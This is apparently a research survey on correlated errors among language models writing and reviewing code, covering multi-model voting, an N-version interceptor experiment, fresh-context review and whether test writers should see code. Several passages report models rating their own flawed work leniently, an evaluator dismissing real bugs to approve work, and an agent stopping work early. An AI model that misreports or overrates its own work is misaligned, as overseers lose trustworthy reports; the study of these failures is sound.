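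A large panel of models adds little when their errors are this correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n votes with an average correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, but people often disagree about these items, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

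*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one. With code, a developer can often run a program to find out which of two models is right.

### Forty-eight versions of one program

Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the missile-interceptor specification that Knight and Leveson had given to students. The program checks radar data against 15 geometric conditions and combines the results according to supplied rules. Each agent also received 15 examples of inputs and outputs and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers. The instructions did not suggest an algorithm.

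Ron and colleagues used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 failed to deliver the program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output on at least one of 200 random tests. The remaining 48 programs ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

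Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, this happened on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected.

In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This count is only possible if one group of 16 programs shares every failure, which accounts for 120 pairs, and two other programs match each other. The group of 16, a third of all the programs, had in effect the same bug. The breakdown by language implies that four of them were written in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. They came from every agent system except Codex, whose admitted programs never failed.

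The bug affects two of the conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a faulty program reports that the points don't fit, although they do.

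A smaller group of faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points, and the specification leaves open whether to compare the angle on one side with slightly less than 180 degrees or the angle on the other side with slightly more. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can disagree in borderline cases because the supplied comparison function treats numbers as equal when their relative difference is small. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference program used the other. The remaining faults included a wrong formula for the radius of a circumcircle and a program that measured the distance to a line segment where the specification called for an infinite line.

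Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the errors in the angle conditions, but the circle conditions, as they describe them, are clear. The agents got the geometry wrong there, much as Knight and Leveson's students did with other conditions. Better wording might not have prevented these errors, but a worked example with three points nearly in a line might have.

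Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. The share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. About a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, where the faulty programs always outvote the third.

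The experiment used a single specification, which has circulated since the 1980s and may appear in the models' training data. Each combination wrote only one program, so the results can't separate the effect of changing models from variation between runs.

### Contest problems, with repeats

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) included those repeats. It used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for AI. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded the solutions that failed a set of three basic tests, which were about 41% of the total.

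If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they will share F₁F₂/T failures on average. Nogueira and colleagues subtract this expected number from the actual number and divide by the standard deviation to get a score, Z. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. If they fail the same three tests, Z is 3. On ordinary inputs, the average Z was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average Z was 3.39, and 72% of pairs did. These figures may overstate how much worse edge cases are, because the edge-case suites were about twice as long and Z grows with the number of tests even if the degree of overlap stays the same.

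Two programs by the same model shared more failures than two by different models. Changing the language made a smaller difference, and changing the style of prompt made almost none. The same order appeared when the researchers simulated majority votes. Groups of three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. All 12 models gained more from being grouped with other models than with copies of themselves.

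This is good evidence that changing models reduces correlated errors in code, but weaker evidence for using a mixture of models. On average, programs solved their problems completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised that to 91%. The best single model, GPT-OSS, reached 98%, and no combination beat it. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

Researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. One problem asks which values on a grid are connected. Its 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the layout. Two models can share a misunderstanding even when their programs fail on different inputs, so counts of shared failures may understate how alike the models are.

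Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models in these results, whereas the multiple-choice studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that accurate models were more alike. The reason may be that weak models shared simple errors that strong models avoided. In one problem, for example, 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly came from four models, and none came from the strongest ones. These results don't show whether two leading models share the harder errors that remain, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available.

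Models can also differ greatly in what they get right. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tried 13 combinations of models and agents on real security vulnerabilities. Of these vulnerabilities, 98 were repaired by at least one combination, but only five were repaired by all 13. The best combination repaired 53. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. A team can benefit from them only if it can reliably tell which repair works.

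### When both programs have to fail

Running two programs as a "one-out-of-two" system is like using a pair of reviewers, because the system fails on an input only if both programs do. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much more reliable such pairs are than single programs in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They used three contest problems, 14 models and four programming languages, and compared the AI programs with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools were common.

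Their reliability ratio is

R = PFD_A / PFD_AB.

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) here means the share of tests that a program fails. PFD_A is the average for single programs, PFD_AB is the average for pairs, and R is PFD_A divided by PFD_AB. If single programs fail one test in 100 and pairs fail one in 1,000, R is 10. If single programs fail with probability p and failures are independent, pairs would fail with probability p², so R would be 1/p, or 100 in this example. The independence line on a graph of R against p shows these values. Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how R changed as p fell.

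| Problem | Failure rate of single programs | R for two human programs | R for two AI programs | R for one of each | R if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

When both AI programs came from the same pool, R stayed below the independence line on all three problems, meaning the programs failed together more often than independent programs would. AI pairs did better than human pairs in some cases and worse in others. Pairs of one human program and one AI program usually did best. For some pools on the 3n+1 problem, their R rose above the line, meaning each program tended to work where the other failed.

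Mixing programming languages also helped. For the 3n+1 problem, at a failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java gave an R of 44,378. R would be 20,000 if the programs failed independently, and it was only 4,790 when AI programs were paired without regard to language. This result may depend on the problem, because Nogueira and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from changing languages, and in Ron and colleagues' experiment the same circle bug appeared in all three languages.

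The largest ratios can be misleading because few faulty programs remain at very low failure rates, so a single leftover bug can determine the result. Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 2.9 million for human programs paired with programs from open-weight models, but warn that it is deceptive because the human program supplies almost all of the reliability. Their AI pool also combines programs from all 14 models. A random pair may come from one model or from two, so the study does not show how much using a different model adds to reliability.

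The six main studies varied different things, and each leaves something unseparated.

| Study | Task | What varied | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Developer, architecture, accuracy | Shared misconceptions and tempting wrong options |
| Goel and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Accuracy, instruction training, architecture | Training method and training data |
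| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims | Family, size | Shared misconceptions and shared weaknesses of the probes |
| Ron and colleagues | One specification | Agent system, model, language | Change of model and variation between runs |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 224 contest problems | Model, language, prompt | Similarity of models and difficulty of tests |
| Almeida and colleagues | Three contest problems | Language, randomness setting, human or AI author | Pairs from one model and pairs from two |

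### Why the same faults recur

Eckhardt and Lee argued that human programmers make the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for everyone. That probably explains some of the mistakes AI models share, but which inputs are hard depends on who is writing the program. On the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of the human programs failed 3,725 of Almeida and colleagues' 5,000 tests, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators to measure difficulty and found that it explained less than 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined coding tasks that models fail and found only a weak link between failure and the complexity of the correct solution.

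The same paper describes a task that every model mistook for the well-known "balanced brackets" exercise, in which a program checks that each opening bracket has a closing one. This would be expected if the models had all learned from the same textbooks and websites. Almeida and colleagues also suspect shared training data, and note that the models did badly in Pascal, which has fewer examples to learn from. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these experiments changed the training data while keeping the rest of the model the same. Memorization of answers is a less likely cause. Nogueira and colleagues argue that if models were reproducing solutions they had seen, the strongest models would have had the most similar failures, but their failures were the least similar.

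Mistakes that come from a shared interpretation of a specification are easier to identify, because a person can check the wording. The angle conditions in the interceptor program are one example. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* found others in a benchmark whose tests required details missing from the instructions. Stronger models filled the gaps with assumptions that were reasonable in general but wrong for the tests, while a Llama model sometimes succeeded by taking the instructions literally. A weaker model may therefore be useful for a second reading of a specification, even if nobody would choose it to write the code.

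These causes need different remedies. A clearer specification with worked examples can correct a shared misreading for every model at once. For a habit, such as using the circumcircle by default, a test on a well-chosen input is more likely to help. Changing models helps only to the extent that the new model lacks the habit, and the 16 identical failures show how widespread a habit can be.

### Writing errors and checking errors

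Most of the evidence on code is about models writing programs, not reviewing them. A model that would choose the right circle when writing from scratch might still accept the circumcircle in someone else's code, because the formula is standard and the code is tidy. Another model might make that mistake when writing but catch it when reviewing, after trying three points nearly in a line. So 16 models that write the same bug might not all miss it as reviewers.

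There is some direct evidence that a model's weaknesses differ between writing and checking. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 both wrote mathematical proofs and checked proofs for errors. Faulty reasoning and faulty structure made up about 30% of its failures as a writer, but nearly 90% of the errors it overlooked as a checker. The proofs it checked may have contained more errors of those kinds, but a developer still could not have used its record as a writer to predict which errors it would overlook.

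Checkers' mistakes may also overlap less than builders' do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On coding tasks, the models' errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. This may be a reason to rotate checkers, but the errors include false alarms as well as misses. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

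A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the builder is probably more likely to approve them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes on multiple-choice questions resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked.

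*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as checkers on solutions by 15 models. Wrong solutions by strong models were harder to reject because they stayed consistent with an early mistake, while weak models often contradicted themselves. As models get better at writing code, they leave fewer bugs, but the remaining bugs may be harder for any reviewer to notice.

Models also seem especially lenient toward their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had produced them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for how readily each checker accepted answers and how convincing each model's errors were.

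## What does a fresh context change when the model stays the same?

The models in *Verification Mirage* judged their own wrong answers leniently, even though each one did so in a fresh context. A new session removes the conversation but keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model knows and how it tends to behave. Suppose Claude calculates a discount by dividing by the wrong price. A new Claude session may well catch the error if it came from a plan Claude wrote earlier in the chat, but will probably approve it if Claude habitually calculates discounts that way.

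Two findings from 2024 started this line of research. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for that writing, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026). Later experiments have tried to determine how much of the failed self-correction and self-preference comes from the conversation and how much from the model's weights.

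### Four ways a conversation can mislead a reviewer

A language model continues the text in front of it, so mistakes in that text can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At each turn, a model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With the length of the history held constant, accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Removing the history reduced the problem. Reasoning before each answer also reduced it, and Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

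Reasoning gives less protection on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, with or without a wrong draft solution. On a test of code reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89% without a draft and 81% with one. The strongest models lost less, and on some tests they lost nothing. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not fix this. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft in structure. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than 75% of seven models' wrong answers on a science test repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

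Cheng and colleagues' drafts often came from other models, so the effect doesn't depend on which model made the mistake. This limits how much a new session can help a code reviewer, because the new session removes the discussion of the discount formula, but the reviewer still reads the faulty formula in the code.

A model may also keep an answer because it has already given it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, sometimes adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. When it could see its first choice and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

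The same model was also too easily swayed by criticism. With its first answer hidden, it reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as probability theory would justify. A builder might therefore keep a wrong formula until someone objects, but also abandon a correct one after a mistaken objection. Kumaran and colleagues also found both tendencies in GPT-4o, but current coding models may behave differently.

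The evidence on models' preference for their own output is less clear. One explanation, which Khullar and colleagues take from earlier work, is that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. A new session would not change that. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found less of this preference than expected when ten models scored work without knowing who had written it, and most of that disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good work from bad. But all ten gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as someone else's, so it seems sensible not to tell a reviewer who wrote the code.

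Finally, a long history can make a model overlook the requirements. Song cites research showing that models give less attention to the middle of a long input, and that the performance of 18 models declined as their input grew. A session that produces code can easily exceed 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while the finished work might take up 5,000. Long histories affect newer models less. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and that Opus 4.5 largely did not.

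Long sessions can also get stuck. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had a single agent spend 8 to 12 hours rebuilding a program. They then either continued the session or cleared its context every three hours, keeping the code. In all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two GPT models, the fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour, but they finished clearly ahead in only one. In that one, the old session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The study does not establish why a fresh context helps, and its agents were building programs, not reviewing them.

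| Source of the error | What a new session removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mistakes in the text | Discarded attempts and explanations | Mistakes in the code and tests under review |
| Commitment to a stated answer | The statement and the plan behind it | Any tendency to reach the same answer again |
| Preference for its own output | Signs in the conversation that the model is the author | Familiarity with its own style |
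| A long history | Old messages and command output | A long specification or a large codebase |

The middle column applies only if the session is fresh. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that forks, helpers that inherit the whole conversation, are on by default. It advises checking that a reviewer's first output shows no knowledge of the earlier work.

### Correcting someone else's mistake

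A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench* by showing models the same error in two places. In one example, the error was answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model corrected the answer when it was in the user's message but not when it was in the model's own reply.

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

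1 − P(correct answer | error is the model's) / P(correct answer | error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message and 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 models that do not reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

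These errors were planted, and a model might never make them itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This figure is more useful to a developer who hopes a new session will catch a model's mistakes, and it suggests that most would go uncaught.

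Khullar and colleagues found a larger benefit with code. They had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The models gave their ratings either in the conversation where they had written the patch or in a new one, where the patch appeared in the user's message. The project's tests showed which patches worked.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new context, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. AUROC fell mainly because the model gave incorrect patches higher ratings in the original conversation.

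When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the layout of the conversation made the patches look like Claude's own. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had actually written. In a related test on insecure code, extra reasoning did not consistently improve the results. Stating who had written a patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten, a much weaker effect than *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* suggests. The results may differ because the two studies had models judge different kinds of work.

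This is the clearest evidence that a new session improves a model's judgment of its own code. But a score of 0.99 suggests that the bad patches were easy to recognize from a neutral position. Each patch also came from a single step, whereas a real coding session may run for hours.

### Cross-Context Review

Song's experiment tested whether the model could find errors, a harder task than rating the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. In one, a date function counted Saturdays as business days. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

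Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A reviewer that reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, has a precision of 50%. If there were five planted errors, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. Song calculated F1 for each artifact and averaged the results.

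| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The artifact and the full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The artifact and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

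Only the fresh session's lead over the second review in the same session was statistically significant (p = 0.004 after adjusting for three comparisons). The fresh session's lead over the subagent fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Even the significant difference varied widely between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% against 18.7% in the first run, 25.0% against 22.5% in the second, and 23.7% against 23.9% in the third.

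The first version of the paper claimed much more than the revision. Based on tests of the first run alone, it reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. It also reported that the ranking held in every run, but the fresh session came first only in the first run. While rechecking the records, Song also found that in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The revision excludes that run because those descriptions might not have been genuine model output. If the run had been included, all three comparisons would have been significant.

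Unlike the same-session reviewer, the fresh reviewer had neither the conversation nor the original request. The subagent helps separate the effects of these two differences because it had the request but not the conversation. It scored 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for a single review with both. Song did not test that difference for significance, but the scores provide no evidence that removing the conversation alone improved the review.

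The reviews also differed in language, since the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artifacts, and the other two kinds were in English. Claude may reason better in English, but the English reviews may also have scored too low because the scoring software compared keywords with Korean descriptions. The results may also understate the value of a fresh session because the errors were planted, and the original conversation probably contained no arguments for them. A builder that makes a real error, such as misunderstanding a discount formula, may have spent several messages explaining why its version is right.

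So a developer who has already asked for one review in the original session should probably run the next one in a new session. The experiment doesn't show that a fresh review beats a first review in the old session. Extra rounds of review don't seem to help. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that one fresh review was enough, though it builds on figures that Song has since withdrawn. Song's later experiment with several models, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that fresh sessions of the same model and of a different model catch partly different errors.

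### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

The application-building system that Anthropic described in March 2026 changes the session, the evidence and the instructions all at once. A generator builds each application from the planner's specification, and a separate evaluator tests it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, explaining that the roles were split because agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

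A separate evaluator still graded other models' work generously. In early runs, Claude found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

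Before each stage of building, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. One stage, a level editor for a video game maker, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the running application and graded it on functionality, visual design, code quality and how fully it delivered the product. The stage failed if any of these scores fell below the threshold. Agreeing on the criteria in advance makes the evaluation more concrete, but it also means the evaluator can adopt the generator's misreading of the task.

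Anthropic asked both the full system and a single agent to build a game maker. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable, though a wall blocked the player's path. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. A later, simpler version with Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

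These are single runs, and the full system also had a planner and a much longer specification, so the runs can't show how much the separate evaluator contributed. The evaluator's value also depended on the generator. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

### What a fresh reviewer no longer knows

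Suppose the shop's owner tells Claude during the build that clearance items must never appear under the discount filter, and nobody adds this to the specification. A reviewer with a fresh context won't know the rule, so it can't notice if Claude forgets it. If Claude follows the rule, the reviewer may report the missing clearance items as a bug, and a builder that accepts the report may then break correct code.

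*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) measured this loss on 47 software designs. The researchers left three decisions out of each design document, then gave it to fresh reviewers, either alone or with a scripted conversation that included those decisions. Reviewers with the conversation found about one more of the missing decisions per document. Both groups did about equally well on defects visible in the document itself. This may be why the original request didn't help Song's subagent, since many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were visible without the request.

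A reviewer with a fresh context can also lack the surrounding code. In *VulContextBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 looked for security flaws in 111 code changes. It identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the relevant code from the rest of the project. Read access to the project lets the reviewer see that code without the builder's conversation.

Decisions such as the clearance rule have to be written down. Anthropic similarly says that clearing a builder's context works only if the handoff document holds enough for the next session to continue, and that it adds time and expense. A reviewer's handoff can be shorter, since it needs only the decision that clearance items stay out of the list, and perhaps who made it.

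*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a review system at the company GA technologies that gives its reviewers different amounts of information. All start without the conversation history. One sees only the source code, others can consult outside sources, and another has rules drawn from past review comments and reads only those it judges relevant to the change.

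## Should the model that writes the tests see the code?

A model that writes tests needs to know how to call the program and what the right answers are. The right answers should come from the specification. Many tools also give the model the source code, but that code may produce wrong answers.

Suppose the shop's specification promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the builder writes `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. A test writer that reads this line will see that $50 is the boundary and therefore a good amount to test. It then works out that the code charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and writes a test that requires the charge. The test passes, and the suite now requires the buggy behavior. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls taking a test's expected result from the program under test "circularity of error".

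### Reaching a fault without detecting it

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct program give different outputs on the test's input. It detects the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one, which requires the test to have the right expected value.

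| Test | What the faulty code does | Correct result | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 order, expects free delivery | Free delivery | Free delivery | No | No |
| $50 order, expects a charge | Charge | Free delivery | Yes | No |
| $50 order, expects free delivery | Charge | Free delivery | Yes | Yes |

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The delivery rule is a single line, so any one of these tests gives it 100% coverage, whatever result the test expects.

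*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between triggering a fault and detecting it in AI-written code. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks, some from deliberately flawed descriptions, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. For each model and task, the researchers kept only the fault that was hardest to trigger, and only if fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered it, which left 6,066 faults.

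They then drew test suites from a pool of AI-written tests until each suite matched the whole pool on one of three criteria. The first was statement coverage, which is essentially line coverage. The second was branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision in the code, such as charging or not charging for delivery. The third was the number of small, deliberate errors the suite catches. The suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only 1% to 2% under any criterion. On MBPP, one of the four benchmarks, suites chosen for branch coverage triggered about 80% of GPT-5-mini's faults but detected only 0.4%.

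Wrong expected values also account for most of the bad tests that models write for other reasons. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted GPT-4's incorrect tests by cause in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. When GPT-4 worked from the task description alone, 99.3% of its incorrect tests had a wrong expected value, and almost none had an invalid input.

### Tests written from the description alone

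Konstantinou and colleagues directly tested whether hiding the code helps. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, with tasks from three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems that involve many software libraries).

Each model wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers discarded programs that were correct, crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A model could repair a test suite that would not run, but it could not change the expected values to match the program's output.

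Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected subtle faults. Hamidi and colleagues used the same five models with a stricter filter, and their detection rates were 1% to 2%. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either percentage.

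The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each model lost, compared with its own result from the description alone. In every column, the model could see the faulty program.

| Model | Description and code | Summarizes the code first | Reasons step by step first | Checks its own tests | Keeps the coding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
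| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

All 25 losses are statistically significant. Once a model had the code, it made little use of the description. Removing the description and leaving only the code increased the loss by 1.9 points on average.

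Two of the columns cover common prompting techniques. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the program's expected behavior before it writes any tests. With chain-of-verification, it drafts a suite, answers questions about possible mistakes in the draft and then corrects it. Neither technique made up for seeing faulty code. The study did not try them with a model that saw only the description, so they might still help in that case.

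More tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage was above 92% in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and condition, so a developer could not have used it to notice the difference in fault detection.

For the last column, the researchers kept the whole exchange in which the model received the task and produced the faulty program, then asked it for tests. In the first column, the model saw the same description and program in a new session. The losses in the two columns differ by less than three points for every model, and neither column is consistently better. A new session therefore helped very little with test writing when it still contained the code, and the gain came from leaving the code out. However, the conversation was short, and a real session with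 hours of planning and argument might do more harm.

Tests written from the description alone kept their advantage even when the description was poor. On MBPP, the researchers replaced the original descriptions with versions that left out details, used vaguer words or had altered syntax and formatting. Tests from these weaker descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests from the description and code together. For some models, they even did better than tests from the original descriptions, though not consistently. MBPP's tasks are simple enough that a model can often guess the intent, so a vague specification for a large product could weaken the tests more.

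Konstantinou and colleagues call the description-only condition a "test-driven workflow," after the practice of writing tests before code. But a model in a fresh session with only the description has the same information whether or not the program exists yet. A team could therefore generate the tests before, during or after the build pass, as long as the test writer can't read the code. The study did not try having one agent write the tests and then the program in the same session, which is the way many developers practice test-driven development.

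### What a different model would change

Each model in this experiment tested only its own faulty programs, so the gain of about 11 points came from changing what the test writer could see. The experiment can't show whether GPT would copy Claude's bugs less often than Claude would, and Konstantinou and colleagues warn that workflows with several models may behave differently.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They gave 11 models a task description and either a correct or a faulty program, had them write tests, and measured accuracy as the share of tests that a correct program passes. Seeing a faulty program instead of a correct one lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points when the programs came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written them itself.

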